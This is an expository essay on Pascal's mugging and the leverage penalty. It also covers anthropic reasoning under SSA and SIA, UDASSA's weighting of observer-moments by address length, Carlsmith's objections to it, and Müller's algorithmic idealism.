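Yudkowsky's own reaction would be to doubt the prior. Suppose you gave a specific claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then saw evidence that favored it by ten billion to one. Updating by Bayes's theorem would raise the probability to 10⁻⁹⁰. Yudkowsky thinks you should instead ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks or the original 10⁻¹⁰⁰ was wrong. People with good priors should almost never see evidence that strong for a claim they had thought so unlikely.

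The mugger replies that if a hole in the sky would persuade you to take him seriously, you must already think his claim probable enough for that evidence to make it believable, and that probability multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives is enough that you should pay him now. Yudkowsky admits that his position is inconsistent. Nobody has the computing power to work out everything their assumptions imply, so he is willing to revise a prior when he sees strong evidence against it, but not when somebody asks him to imagine the evidence.

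That is harder to write into a program, and Yudkowsky wanted a prior that a self-improving AI could use. A commenter asks why such an AI wouldn't alter itself in advance so that it treats any hole in the sky as a hallucination, since it would consider a hallucination far more likely than an honest offer. Yudkowsky concedes that this part of his proposal is underspecified, and he ended up calling the whole problem wide open.

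### People on Earth

The leverage penalty might seem to rule out the belief that we matter much. About a hundred billion people have ever lived, for up to a century each. Yudkowsky very loosely estimates that the galaxies within our reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. If no one else is out there, people on Earth could decide whether any of that life ever exists. He puts the prior probability of being in such a position at around 10⁻⁶⁸.

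But 10⁶⁸ is only about 2²²⁶, so 226 bits of evidence would be enough to overcome it. By his figures, your eyes send your brain about a megabit every second. If almost no one except an early human would ever see the room you are sitting in, looking around it should convince you that you are an early human.

Thinking that you are special among humans adds little improbability. Suppose 10,000 people make a major contribution to preventing a catastrophe that would have deprived us of the galaxies. Being one of them rather than any of the other hundred billion humans is less likely by another factor of ten million, or about 23 bits. Anyone who accepts the first 226 bits should not find another 23 too much to believe.

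Yudkowsky treats the penalty as a rule about consistency rather than modesty. If you think you can affect N people, you must also think your experiences are rare enough to identify someone in that position. Your experiences can be that rare when 10⁸⁰ centuries of life are at stake, but not when a googolplex of people are, because huge numbers of them would have the same experiences by chance.

One commenter illustrates this with a planet of 3↑↑↑3 people, where Catherine has just won the lottery. Someone dressed as an official arrives and asks for her identity card. As a prank, one person in every 7.6 trillion is dressing up as an official today and running off with people's cards. Pranksters are a tiny share of the population, but the planet has so many people that they still vastly outnumber the one real official. Catherine should keep her card unless the prize is vastly more valuable to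 her than the card.

The commenter adds that anyone standing next to Catherine should give the official the same odds as she does, because standing beside somebody who can save 3↑↑↑3 people is about as improbable as being that person. This answers another reader, who had wondered whether bystanders could believe the mugger more readily than his victim does, since they have no leverage themselves.

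### Why complexity still matters

Before the stranger provides any evidence, L is 1, so his offer amounts to one expected life for five dollars. Yudkowsky imagines a customer who finds this a fair price but not a great one. The customer haggles the stranger down to a penny for 3↑↑↑3/500 lives, gives that a probability of 500/3↑↑↑3, and happily accepts. The leverage penalty stops large numbers from mattering, but every such offer is still worth one expected life, however ridiculous the story behind it, so the total over all possible offers is infinite.

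The complexity weight fixes this. If the story takes K bits to describe, its prior becomes 2⁻ᴷ/N, and for very large N the expected number of lives is

L × 2⁻ᴷ

A billion to one is about 30 bits of evidence. If the story takes 200 bits, the offer is worth only about 2⁻¹⁷⁰ of a life even after the sky has opened. Yudkowsky's figure of a billion lives therefore leaves out a large part of his final proposal. With the right evidence, a person could overcome this penalty in a few seconds, unlike the 1/N penalty.

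### Two rules for reasoning about who you are

The leverage penalty assumes that you could have been anyone. The two standard rules for reasoning from that assumption give different answers here.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from your reference class, meaning all the observers you count yourself among. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for worlds with more observers, in proportion to their number.

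*Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), describes a test case. A machine in an empty world tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates two people in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. If it lands tails, the machine creates only the person with the black beard. Anyone it creates knows this setup. You wake up in the dark, then the light comes on and you see that your beard is black.

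Under SSA, you had a 1/2 chance of a black beard if the coin landed heads and were certain to have one if it landed tails. So you should give tails a probability of 2/3. Under SIA, heads starts out twice as likely as tails because it creates twice as many people. Learning that your beard is black then brings the odds back to even.

Bostrom rejects SIA, mostly because it supports the presumptuous philosopher's certainty that the universe is large. But SSA needs a reference class, and Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, complains that nobody can say what belongs in one. It is unclear, for example, whether a program that prints one of its own variables counts as an observer, or whether two mirrors facing each other do. He suggests sampling from pieces of physics instead of observers, and notes that Hanson proposed something similar.

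Yudkowsky's division rule does this. An agent who starts with a probability of 2⁻ᴷ for a world of n nodes, and then applies SSA with every node in the reference class, gives each node 2⁻ᴷ/n, which is exactly its share under the rule. If m of the nodes have your evidence, the probability that you are one of them is proportional to

2⁻ᴷ × m/n

A commenter under *Pascal's Muggle* describes the rule in just this way and adds that most members of this reference class aren't observers in any normal sense.

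SIA would undo the division. Suppose two worlds each have a complexity weight of 1/4, one with 10 people and the other with 1,000, and nothing else in either. Under the division rule, each person has 1/40 in the first world and 1/4,000 in the second. SIA multiplies the first world by 10 and the second by 1,000, so everyone in both worlds ends up with 1/4. In general,

2⁻ᴷ × n × (1/n) = 2⁻ᴷ

Each node now has the full complexity weight of its world. For the worlds with 3↑↑n people, the sum of their values diverges again, as it did before Yudkowsky's division. The weights also can't serve as probabilities, because the boosted weights of the worlds add up to infinity and can't be rescaled to sum to 1.

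Another commenter points out that Hanson accepts SIA, which is a little awkward here. The commenter says Hanson would boost a world by the number of copies of him with his present observations. A world where one copy of you can save N different people gets no boost, while a world where N copies of you all hear the same offer from liars gets a boost of N. If the two worlds are equally complex, the odds are N to 1 that you are talking to a liar, so the leverage penalty still holds when comparing these two worlds. But for every n there is also a short program for a world with 3↑↑n copies of you, so the total is still infinite.

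The penalty also depends on the reference class. Bostrom suggests that observers with different information may belong in different classes. If someone who has just seen a black beard is in a class only with others who know the same thing, then everyone in that class has a black beard whichever way the coin landed, and the probability of tails stays at 1/2. Choosing the class this way would also remove the leverage penalty, because the number of people you could save doesn't matter if they aren't in your reference class.

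This would be tempting in the earlier example of a world whose hypercomputers run any number of happy lives. Suppose each of those people has a sign floating before their eyes saying they are in a simulation. You see no sign, so you know you aren't one of them. Yudkowsky wasn't sure whether you should still count them when working out how unusual your position is. He thought the missing sign might be evidence against living in a world where nearly everybody has one, but he noticed that this looked like the doomsday argument.

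The doomsday argument uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to predict that humanity will die out fairly soon. If there will be 10⁸⁰ centuries of human life, only about one in 10⁶⁹ of them belongs to somebody as early as us, whereas if we die out soon, nearly all of them do. You can't tell which is true by looking around your room, because people on a doomed Earth would see the same room.

Counting nodes instead of observers avoids this. The galaxies contain roughly the same number of physical events whether or not people ever settle them, so early humans make up the same fraction of the nodes in both cases, and we can infer nothing about the future from their existence. Yudkowsky's optimism about Earth therefore works much better with his own reference class than with the usual one. Counting nodes doesn't save the dark energy equations, though, because a universe that can support a googolplex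 of people has far more nodes than one that can't.

### Dividing by N twice

Hanson's penalty makes it improbable that you can save N people, while the division rule makes each of those people count for less. Either is enough to cancel N, so applying both is a mistake.

Suppose a world has a complexity weight of 1/100 and contains 1,000 people, one of whom can save them all. Each life is worth 1, and there are no other nodes.

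| Method | Chance of being the one who chooses | Weight of each life | Expected value of saving everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | 1/100 | 1 | 10 |
| Penalise the position | 1/100,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Weight the lives | 1/100 | 1/1,000 | 0.01 |
| Do both | 1/100,000 | 1/1,000 | 0.00001 |

If the world had a million people instead, the answer would still be 0.01 under either adjustment alone. With both, it would fall by another factor of a thousand. An agent that used both would care less about saving a world the more people lived in it, and would hardly care about saving a large enough one.

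The two adjustments also agree about the mugger. In the earlier two-world calculation, which weighted the lives, m₀ of the n₀ nodes in the ordinary world A would each lose c by paying, while paying in B, whose program was d bits longer, gave u to a fraction f of its n₁ nodes. To penalise the position instead, suppose that one node in B is in your situation. The odds that you are in B rather than A are then

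2⁻ᵈ × (1/n₁) to m₀/n₀

In B, your payment does a total of f × n₁ × u of good, so you should pay if

2⁻ᵈ × (1/n₁) × fn₁u > (m₀/n₀) × c

The n₁ cancels, leaving 2⁻ᵈ × fu > m₀c/n₀, the same condition as before. The penalty also applies to the ordinary world, because being one particular person on one particular street is also very improbable.

The same number can be read as a small chance of being important or as a small share of reality. A commenter adds a third reading, that we care less about each person when there are more of them, and says the three are mathematically equivalent. The commenter isn't sure which one Yudkowsky meant, but thinks it was the first and that he was wrong. If you choose a policy for everyone in your situation at once, as an updateless agent does, you never ask which of them you are, so there is no improbable position to penalise. Tomasik changed his mind in 2015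 and now holds a similar view, that you should regard yourself as all of your copies at once and drop most anthropic reasoning.

The readings do differ in what you have to believe. If N only reduces the weight of each life, the man under the open sky can believe what he sees and the physicist can accept the equations, but both must also accept that each of a googolplex of people counts for very little. That seems better than having to deny good evidence, although it brings back the average-utilitarian problems of the division rule.

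### Simulations in series

Most of the time, then, it makes no difference to your decisions which adjustment you use. The thread contains two cases where it might.

In the first, the mugger runs simulations of human civilisation one after another. In each of them he picks somebody and makes an offer: for five dollars, he will keep one speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Almost everyone tells him to get lost. The commenter who invented this case points out that perhaps one person in a billion can affect a googolplex of others, so the position isn't especially rare. If your chance of being in it is one in a billion, the expected number of specks you could prevent is

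10⁻⁹ × 10^(10¹⁰⁰) = 10^(10¹⁰⁰ − 9)

and subtracting 9 from a googol makes no real difference. Nor does multiplying by the complexity weight.

Hanson's penalty fails here because its derivation depends on only a few people being responsible for each fate. In this series, up to a googolplex of people could have prevented the same speck. We could insist on a prior of 1/N anyway, but we could no longer derive it by counting the people in that position.

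Weighting value works better. Suppose each simulation has n nodes, with one person who hears the offer and one eye at risk of a speck. A speck is worth −s, and losing five dollars is worth −c. If you alone pay, you prevent a googolplex of specks, but the series has at least a googolplex times n nodes, so the googolplex cancels and you raise the average value of the series by at most s/n.

If everyone who hears the offer reasons as you do, the result is even clearer. When they all pay, each simulation loses five dollars and avoids one speck, so the average changes by

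(s − c)/n

They should all refuse unless a speck of dust is worse than losing five dollars. The first calculation made the offer look very good because it counted the same speck once for each person who could have prevented it.

The mugger could change his offer so that each payment prevents a different speck. People in the later simulations would then risk up to a googolplex of specks each time. Whether weighting value still works depends on whether local value has a limit. If a single moment can only be so bad, that much harm must be spread over an enormous number of moments. Each simulation then has an enormous number of nodes, so the people who hear the offer are extremely rare, and even the probability penalty works again. But if one moment in one eye could contain the harm of a googolplex of specks, the average could fall without limit, and weighting value would fail too.

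### One very long life

The commenter who imagined the man on television then offers a case with only one victim. A kidnapper claims to have an immortality drug, a spaceship that repairs itself and proof that the universe will last another 3↑↑↑3 years. He threatens to keep you tied up in the ship for all that time unless you give him five dollars.

A penalty based on the number of people affected doesn't apply, because only one person is affected. The penalty has to count observer-moments instead. If the kidnapper is telling the truth, there will be at least 3↑↑↑3 years of experience, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence for you to find yourself at the very beginning.

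Bostrom accepts that you can reason in this way about the moments of a single life. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a man with severe amnesia spends two hours in one room and then an hour in another. At any moment, he should give a probability of 2/3 to being in the first room. Unlike the kidnapper's victim, though, he doesn't know what time it is. One commenter doubts that the argument carries over, because your later self remembers being you, but you don't remember being your later self. If you put moments with different memories in different reference classes, the penalty would disappear altogether.

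Another reply is that the ship would need less than about one chance in 3↑↑↑3 of breaking down each year, and no amount of testing could show that it was that reliable. This is a good reason not to believe in the ship, but it doesn't apply to someone who claims to control a computed world, because a short program with fixed rules can run for 3↑↑↑3 steps without breaking down.

Weighting value avoids these arguments. If the life has T moments and no other nodes exist, each moment gets 1/T of the world's weight. As long as local value is bounded, the weighted value of the whole life is too, whether T is a hundred or 3↑↑↑3, and regardless of which moment you think you might have been.

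### Refusing for a different reason

In 2017, Alex Mennen's criticism of linear value and the leverage penalty prompted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to reply to Yudkowsky. Mowshowitz would refuse to pay the stranger in the alley but would pay him once the sky opened. He still calls the leverage penalty a crude hack. He thinks the probability that the stranger is honest is far higher than one in a googolplex, but he would refuse because of what would happen if people like himself paid.

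Robbers carry guns rather than bananas, he says, because people hand over their money to someone with a gun. If people also handed it over to someone with a banana, robbers would carry bananas. If we pay anybody who names a large enough number, people will name large numbers. So he would treat 3↑↑↑3 and 3↑↑↑↑3 alike when the only support for either number is that somebody said it. He would still care much more about saving 20,000 birds than 2,000 if he could check the figures.

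The hole in the sky changes this. Nobody would open the sky just to cheat him out of five dollars, so a policy of paying people who can do it won't attract many frauds.

This is sensible advice about strangers, and it explains better than Yudkowsky's calculation why the demonstration matters. But one commenter objects that these costs all arise in the ordinary world, so without a leverage penalty, even a tiny probability of saving a googolplex of people outweighs every fraud anyone could commit. Another doubts that paying would have these costs, since hardly anyone would hear that you pay such muggers and then bother to find you for five dollars.

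Mowshowitz answers the first objection by widening the set of people whose choices are correlated with his own to include people in all the other simulated worlds. They face the same decision, and they can't all have the chance to save a googolplex of others. He also says that before anyone makes him an offer, his probability of a genuine one must be extremely low, and that he lets it jump when somebody makes the claim. He grants that ordinary Bayesian reasoning often leads to something much like a leverage penalty, and by this point he seems to be using one, with Yudkowsky's inconsistency added.

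His reasoning about fraud also applies only when someone might be lying. The physicist with the dark energy equations isn't dealing with a swindler, and neither is an agent who, unprompted, thinks of a world with 3↑↑↑3 people. Refusing to reward people for naming large numbers doesn't make those sums converge.

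## What if an observer's weight depends on how briefly it can be described?

Yudkowsky's rule gives every event in a world an equal share of that world's weight, which is impossible if there are infinitely many events. An older proposal bases each share on program length instead, so people who are easier to pick out within a world weigh more.

This proposal came from the everything-list, a mailing list that the cryptographer Wei Dai founded in January 1998 to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. In his invitation, *ANNOUNCE* (1998), he asked what probabilities we should give to the universes we might be in. That June, in *possibilities for I and Q* (1998), he suggested giving probabilities to "observer-instants" instead, in proportion to the universal distribution.

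Hal Finney, another cryptographer, summed up the theory in *UD + ASSA* (2005) as the universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption. People now call it UDASSA. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011. Dai had suggested in *no need for anthropic reasoning* (2001) that we might not need anthropic reasoning, and by 2011 he had given up the theory in favour of updateless choice.

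### The weight of a moment

Finney expanded his post into *Summary of UDASSA*, where he defines an observer-moment by cutting conscious experience into pieces so short that nobody could perceive a change within one. If a string of bits x describes such a moment, its weight is

w(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum covers every program p that outputs x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. This is the universal distribution again, applied to moments instead of whole worlds, so the weights of all moments add up to at most 1.

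The self-selection assumption is that you should regard your present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, using these weights. The weights are absolute, meaning that a moment's weight doesn't depend on which moments came before it.

The number 3 has a much shorter program than any person's experience, so if shorter programs get more weight, it seems you should expect to be the number 3. Finney answers this by comparing only objects similar to us in nature and complexity. This is reasonable, but it means the formula doesn't explain why you are an observer.

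A program could simply list the bits of your experience, but if there were a trillion of them, the program would be about a trillion bits long. Finney strongly suspects that most of our weight comes from much shorter programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that selects an observer in it. Similarly, a picture of a small region of the Mandelbrot set can contain a huge amount of detail, but the formula for the set and the position of the region take very little space to write down.

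If the part that generates the world has K bits and the address has a bits, the program contributes

2^(−(K+a)) = 2⁻ᴷ × 2⁻ᵃ

If the world's program is the shortest one that produces it, the first factor is the world's complexity weight, and the second is the share of that weight that goes to this address.

### What an address costs

Suppose a world has 10⁸⁰ places where an observer-moment could be. Numbering them all takes about 266 bits, since log₂(10⁸⁰) ≈ 266. A place with an address of that length gets a share of 2⁻²⁶⁶, or about 10⁻⁸⁰. So for a typical place, UDASSA gives roughly the same answer as dividing the weight equally.

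Some places have much shorter addresses. For example, a program might need only 30 bits to locate an observer next to the largest black hole or at the first event. That observer's share would then be 2⁻³⁰, or about a billionth, which is some 10⁷¹ times an equal share. Kraft's inequality allows at most 2³⁰ places to have addresses this short, so almost none do. Christiano doubts that black holes are good landmarks, because a program would need a definition of one, but he accepts that simple landmarks would have this effect.

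Other places keep some weight even though special places get extra. An instruction can count all the places in a finite world and use the remaining bits to choose one, with each equally likely. If the instruction takes c bits, every place gets at least 2⁻ᶜ times an equal share. King and Ravid make the general point in *UDASSA*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum: compared with any other way of sampling observers, UDASSA can disadvantage an observer only up to a limit, which depends only on how complicated the other way is.

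An infinite world no longer needs special treatment. Christiano gives the example of an experience that happens a 56-digit number of steps after some natural starting time. Writing that number down takes about 185 bits, and later experiences generally need longer numbers. If place n has an address of 2 log₂ n bits, its share is proportional to 1/n², and these shares have a finite total even if there are infinitely many places.

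This also helps with Boltzmann brains, which a complexity weight for the whole universe couldn't help with. Suppose we address each year after the Big Bang in the same way. Our year, number 13.8 billion, gets a share of about 5 × 10⁻²¹. All the years after year 10⁵⁰⁰ together get only about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, even though there are infinitely many of them.

However, a shorter program could output a Boltzmann brain by first finding you on Earth, then searching the distant future for the first random fluctuation that matches you. This might take only 20 bits more than finding you on Earth. The Boltzmann brain would then have about a millionth of your weight, which is far more than 10⁻⁴⁸⁰ of it but still small enough to ignore for most purposes. On another universal computer, the extra instruction could take fewer than 20 bits, and no later observation would correct the difference.

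### Chance outcomes as part of the address

In the many-worlds interpretation, an address also has to specify which branch you are on. If you have just tossed a fair quantum coin, it takes one bit to specify whether you saw heads or tails. Christiano points out that the two versions of you therefore have equal weight, as they should.

A commenter objects that a run of heads has a shorter description than a jumble of heads and tails, so we should see more simple sequences than we do. Suppose it takes 100 bits to say "every toss from now on is heads". A run of a thousand heads then has a weight of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but nobody would notice the increase because 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is still negligible. For a run of ten heads, the instruction adds only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to the usual 2⁻¹⁰. Christiano similarly replies that once a process has looked random for a while, a sudden switch to a simple pattern is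 as unlikely as a sudden change in the laws of physics.

The program also needs a rule for choosing among branches. Christiano compares the Born rule, which uses the square of the amplitude, with a rule that uses the amplitude itself, and observes that only the Born rule fits what we see. He treats it as part of the laws of physics, which we accept because they are simple and fit the evidence. He doesn't claim to explain why it is true.

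People on the everything-list also discussed a more basic worry about many worlds. The page *Problems with the Universal Distribution* credits Dai with the objection that each branch is such a tiny fraction of the whole that a many-worlds universe contributes essentially nothing to the weight of any observer in it. Only relative weights matter, so this would be fatal only if some other program produced the same experience with fewer bits, and nobody has shown whether one does.

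### Pivotal people with short addresses

Short addresses have a consequence for Hanson's leverage penalty of 1/N. The following calculation is original and doesn't come from Dai, Finney or Christiano.

Suppose a world has a complexity weight of 1/4 and contains 1,000 people, one of whom can save the other 999. Each life is worth 1. If everybody has an equal share of the world's weight, it makes no difference whether we multiply the 999 lives by the chance of being the chooser or weight each life by its share. Now suppose the chooser has a 3-bit address and so gets an eighth of the world's weight, while the others divide the rest.

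| How the world divides its weight | Chance of being the chooser | That chance × 999 lives | Total weighted value of the 999 lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally | 1/4,000 | about 0.25 | about 0.25 |
| An eighth to the chooser | 1/32 | about 31 | about 0.22 |

The two methods no longer agree, and the gap between them grows without limit as the population grows. Suppose a world has 3↑↑↑3 people, and one of them can decide the fate of all the rest. "Find the person whose choice affects the most others" is an address for that person. A program would have to define "person", "choice" and "affects", which might take 10,000 bits. The chooser's share would then be about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, which is vastly larger than one in 3↑↑↑3.

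So the leverage penalty doesn't follow from UDASSA in general. It holds roughly for people with typical addresses, but a person with enormous influence can be located by a short description of that influence. If the agent multiplies the chance of being the chooser by 3↑↑↑3 lives at full value, expected value again favors giving in to the mugger. The sum over worlds with 3↑↑n people also diverges again, because the same 10,000-bit address picks out the chooser in all of them.

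To make the sum converge, the agent has to weight the affected lives too. The weights of all observer-moments add up to at most 1, so the proof for the division rule then also works here, as long as there is a limit to how good or bad a single moment can be.

Weighting the lives also limits what the mugger can offer. Suppose your moment has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and you could spend the five dollars on an ice cream that makes it better by 1 unit. Even if the mugger could improve every other moment by 1 unit, that would be worth at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, times as much as the ice cream, so he can't offer 3↑↑↑3 times as much. That limit is still enormous, so whether to pay depends on the program lengths, as it did under the division rule.

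### Copies and thick wires

Finney says that "copies count", even exact ones. Christiano's explanation is that if a world contains two copies of you, each has its own address, so two programs output the same experience. If the addresses are equally long, the experience gets twice the weight it would have with one copy.

Making more copies of you increases your weight only up to a limit. Suppose a world has 1,024 places, each with a 10-bit address. One copy of you gets 1/1,024 of the world's weight, and 512 copies together get half of it, as much as a single copy with a one-bit address. In this sense, more copies make you easier to find. Once you fill all 1,024 places, you have the world's whole weight and can't get any more.

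The limit also applies to infinitely many copies. If the nth copy in an endless row has a share proportional to 1/n², the first copy has about 61% of the total and the first ten have about 94%. The infinitely many others together have the remaining 6%.

Christiano uses the same reasoning to solve a puzzle about simulated minds. In the puzzle, a computer two atoms thick runs a simulation of you, and we can slice it into two computers, each one atom thick, that both run the same simulation. If the thick computer counts as much as the two thin ones together, some simulations count for more than others just because of their hardware. If it doesn't, slicing it creates value, and we have to say exactly when. That is hard to do if the layers could already run independently before the cut, or if the separate computers keep checking that they are in the same state.

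He accepts the first option. Every address that points to a thin computer corresponds to two that point to the thick computer, one for each layer. The thick computer therefore has twice the weight of a thin one, and slicing it into two thin computers leaves the total weight unchanged.

Dai finds this hard to accept. Suppose you are running on a computer two atoms thick, and its owner lets you choose between being moved to a computer one atom thick and a coin toss that shuts you down if it lands heads. Both would halve your expected weight, so you should be indifferent. But you wouldn't notice the move, and most people would surely prefer it to an even chance of being shut down.

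Christiano assumes that an address works like a set of coordinates. One commenter suggests that the shortest program might instead find the computer early on and then follow it through time. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a computer two atoms thick loses a layer. If addresses are coordinates, the mind inside should expect 2 to 1 odds of keeping both layers, because that outcome has twice as many addresses. A program that follows the computer hardly needs to change when a layer falls off, so the odds stay even. It would need an extra bit only if the computer split in two, to specify which half to follow.

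In Yudkowsky's billion-to-one lottery, a simulated woman tries to make winning likely by having a trillion copies of herself made if she wins. This works if observers are located by coordinates, because the copies have a trillion times as many addresses. A program that follows her, however, has to specify which copy to follow, which takes about 40 bits. Each copy therefore gets about a trillionth of the original weight, and the total stays the same. Yudkowsky wanted weight to be conserved in this way but couldn't derive it.

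UDASSA includes both kinds of program, so the result depends on how many more bits it takes to give the coordinates than to follow her. Nobody knows this number, d. Winning weighs about 1,000 × 2⁻ᵈ times as much as losing, plus the ordinary billionth. If d is more than about 10, the trick no longer makes winning more likely than losing, but d has to reach about 40 to remove most of the distortion.

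Other supporters of UDASSA think that copying an observer adds almost nothing to its weight, because the program could search for a pattern and output it no matter how many times it occurs. Whether they are right also depends on which program is shortest. Whether a second copy of a happy life adds value is a separate moral question.

### Does anyone know the shortest address?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote the most detailed criticism of UDASSA in 2021. He calls the address part of the program a claw, because it reaches into a simulated world and pulls out somebody's observations. He isn't convinced that the shortest programs have separate parts for the world and the claw. A program might save space by using the same bits for both. For example, it could use the bits that define the laws of physics as the coordinates of a place, which would give that place a great deal of weight for no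 apparent reason. Carlsmith asked Christiano about the two-part picture, and Christiano said he didn't straightforwardly endorse it.

Carlsmith thinks the results are implausible even if the picture is right. Suppose God creates a million identical people called Joe in numbered rooms, and the claw finds each by room number. In binary, 1 has one digit and 10 has four. Carlsmith's computer reads random symbols of three kinds, so each extra digit divides the weight by three. The Joe in room 1 therefore gets 27 times as much weight as the Joe in room 10, even though they are equally real and have exactly the same experiences.

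He turns this into a bet. You wake up in room 1 and, with no memory of that, wake up again in room 2. On his figures, each time you wake you should be 75% confident that you are in room 1. You should therefore accept a bet that pays $30 if you are in room 1 and costs $70 if you are in room 2, because you expect to gain $5. But you will make the same bet both times, so you are certain to lose $40 overall.

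A supporter could reply that a claw that picks each room with equal probability also has a short program. If half the weight came from that claw and half from the one that uses room numbers, the probability of room 1 would be 62.5%. You would refuse the bet, which is attractive only above 70%. The example would be less extreme, but the rooms still wouldn't be equally likely, and a bet with better terms would cause the same trouble.

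Carlsmith grants that the shortest claw probably has nothing to do with door numbers, but he expects any claw to favour some people heavily, since a difference of a few bits has a large effect. Making the differences small would also weaken UDASSA's main advantage. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates a million Joes if it lands heads and infinitely many if it lands tails. The self-indication assumption, which favours worlds with more observers, makes you certain of tails but cannot then divide the probability equally among infinitely many Joes. UDASSA can handle this only because Joes far down the row get almost no weight. Carlsmith acknowledges that some inequality is therefore unavoidable in infinite worlds, whether or not UDASSA is the right source of it.

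His most serious objection is that nobody knows what UDASSA implies. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there are 10 people or 90, all with the same experiences. The probability that there are 10 is 1/10 under the self-indication assumption and 1/2 under the self-sampling assumption. Under UDASSA, it could be near 1/10 if each person's address is about the same length in both worlds, or 1/2 if the shortest claw first lists everybody in the world and then picks one at random.

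Carlsmith makes the point more vivid by adding prime-numbered rooms, progressively larger hats, and pigeons that sing Britney Spears songs, any of which might give a shorter way to pick out one of the people. He thinks guessing the shortest claw is unlike ordinary approximate reasoning, because a quick estimate of the odds simplifies an ideal calculation, whereas here he would just be making something up.

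This also applies to some of the theory's apparent successes. Christiano's verdict on thick wires assumes that the claw picks out atoms or places. If it picked out computers instead, the wires' thickness wouldn't matter. In 2011, Christiano called UDASSA the only framework he would feel comfortable using for a real decision, but Carlsmith says he barely knows what using it would look like.

The calculations in this section have the same weakness, since they use addresses chosen to be easy to work with. The convergence result is more secure, because it holds whichever claw is shortest.

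An agent who took UDASSA seriously would also have a reason to shorten its own address. One critic imagines civilisations competing to build the largest golden obelisk in the universe. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ civilisations, and "go to the largest golden obelisk" takes 60 bits to specify. The winner's share of the total weight would be at least 2⁻⁶⁰, about a trillion times an equal share, so a party held around its obelisk would count for more than almost anything else the civilisation could do. The others would respond by building larger obelisks until they had all wasted their resources. They might agree not to compete, but it's still strange that a monument could make the people around it more real.

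### What will you experience next?

Dai's other objection is that UDASSA doesn't tell you what to expect to experience next, which is usually what people want to know. Suppose somebody copies you at noon and then copies the copy at one o'clock. There are now three of you, and if they have equally long addresses, UDASSA gives each the same weight. But that doesn't settle what chance of ending up as the original you should have expected at noon. It could be 1/3, because the three have equal weight, or 1/2, because the first copying split you in two and the original never split again.

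The weights don't settle this, because they belong to separate moments and nothing links one moment to the next. In the pure UDASSA position, as Dai describes it, you don't "remain" yourself or "become" the copy. You make choices that are good for observer-moments, according to their weights. That is enough for someone who wants to do good impartially, but it gives no guidance about what to expect.

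Dai had noticed the gap from the start. In 1998, he put off a theory of personal identity because he thought probabilities for "I will observe X" weren't testable. You have only your present experience and your memories, so you can't check whether it was you who went on to observe X.

The physicist Markus Müller starts with the question that Dai left aside. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2025) develops an approach from his earlier *Law without law*. He imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan her brain and run it as a simulation. She asks her doctor whether she will really wake up in the computer. The doctor replies that there is a person here now and there will be a simulation later, and that this is all there is to know. No experiment could help, since the simulated patient will say that she woke up whether or not she is the same person. Müller still thinks the question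 deserves an answer, and he bases his theory on two postulates:

- **Self states:** there is a set of patterns that one can be at a given moment. The pattern you are now determines everything there is to say about you, including what can be inferred about your past and future.
- **State change:** from your present state x, you will move to another state y at random. The chance of each y is objective, and it's the chance that a universal method of induction would give if it knew x.

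Induction predicts the future by extending regularities from the past. Scientists normally use it to form beliefs about a world that obeys its own laws. Müller instead treats induction itself as the law that determines what you experience next, and doesn't assume that you are located in a world.

Müller's simplest version is the bit model. A state is a finite string of bits, and the next state adds a 0 or a 1 to the end. The chance of each bit is the probability that a universal computer running a random program would print it next, given that it has already printed the string so far. After a long run of n 1s, for example, the chance of a 0 is typically about 1/n. Müller accepts only predictions that hold for every choice of universal computer.

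He first shows that the model agrees with ordinary physics. Suppose a camera films Times Square and stores the pictures as bits. If a computable process generates the bits, then by a known theorem, universal induction will almost certainly converge on the right probabilities. Given enough bits, universal induction would therefore make the same predictions as the laws of physics.

Müller then reverses the theorem. Suppose no world generates the bits, and they follow the chances given by induction. For any computable process μ whose shortest program is K(μ) bits long, those chances have a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)) of converging on the ones μ would give. From then on, things happen to you as if you lived in a world that runs μ. This minimum is about a thousand times as large for a process whose shortest program is 100 bits long as for one whose shortest program is 110 bits long. He takes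 this as a reason why we seem to live in a world with simple laws. But because it's only a minimum, the theorem alone doesn't show that the simpler world is a thousand times as likely.

You can describe another person, such as your friend Bob, from the outside as part of your world. The postulates also give chances for what Bob himself will experience. If his memories contain enough evidence about your world, induction from them will predict that he continues to live in it, so the two descriptions agree and you and Bob share a world.

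They don't always agree. Suppose you run a simulation of a woman called Charlie and put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. Nothing in Charlie's state could have led her to expect this, so the chances for her future stay as they were, and she will probably go on living in a world without the rabbit. You will still see someone on your screen with Charlie's memories who is astonished by the rabbit. Müller calls this person a probabilistic changeling. He thinks the changeling is as conscious as Charlie was, but few of the paths that start from Charlie's state lead to the changeling.

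The same reasoning removes the problem of Boltzmann brains. If one of them matches your present state, you are the pattern it shares with the brain on Earth, rather than either brain. What happens to you next depends on that pattern. It contains many memories of an orderly planet, so induction predicts that you will continue to experience one, however many Boltzmann brains there are. Müller also concludes that shutting down a simulation doesn't generally end the lives of the people in it.

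These results give the theory only limited support. Any universal method of induction would agree with physics in ordinary cases, so the agreement can't show that induction is the underlying law. The theory's distinctive predictions are about private experiences, and Dai thought nobody could test such predictions. Müller accepts that others can't verify them, and hopes to guide people who face choices like the patient's.

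You probably also can't use the bit model to decide whether to expect a 1/2 or a 1/3 chance of being the original after two rounds of copying. Those numbers differ by a factor of only 1.5, and changing the universal computer can alter the probability of a new kind of event by more than that. Müller accepts only predictions that hold for every universal computer, so his approach would leave the question open.

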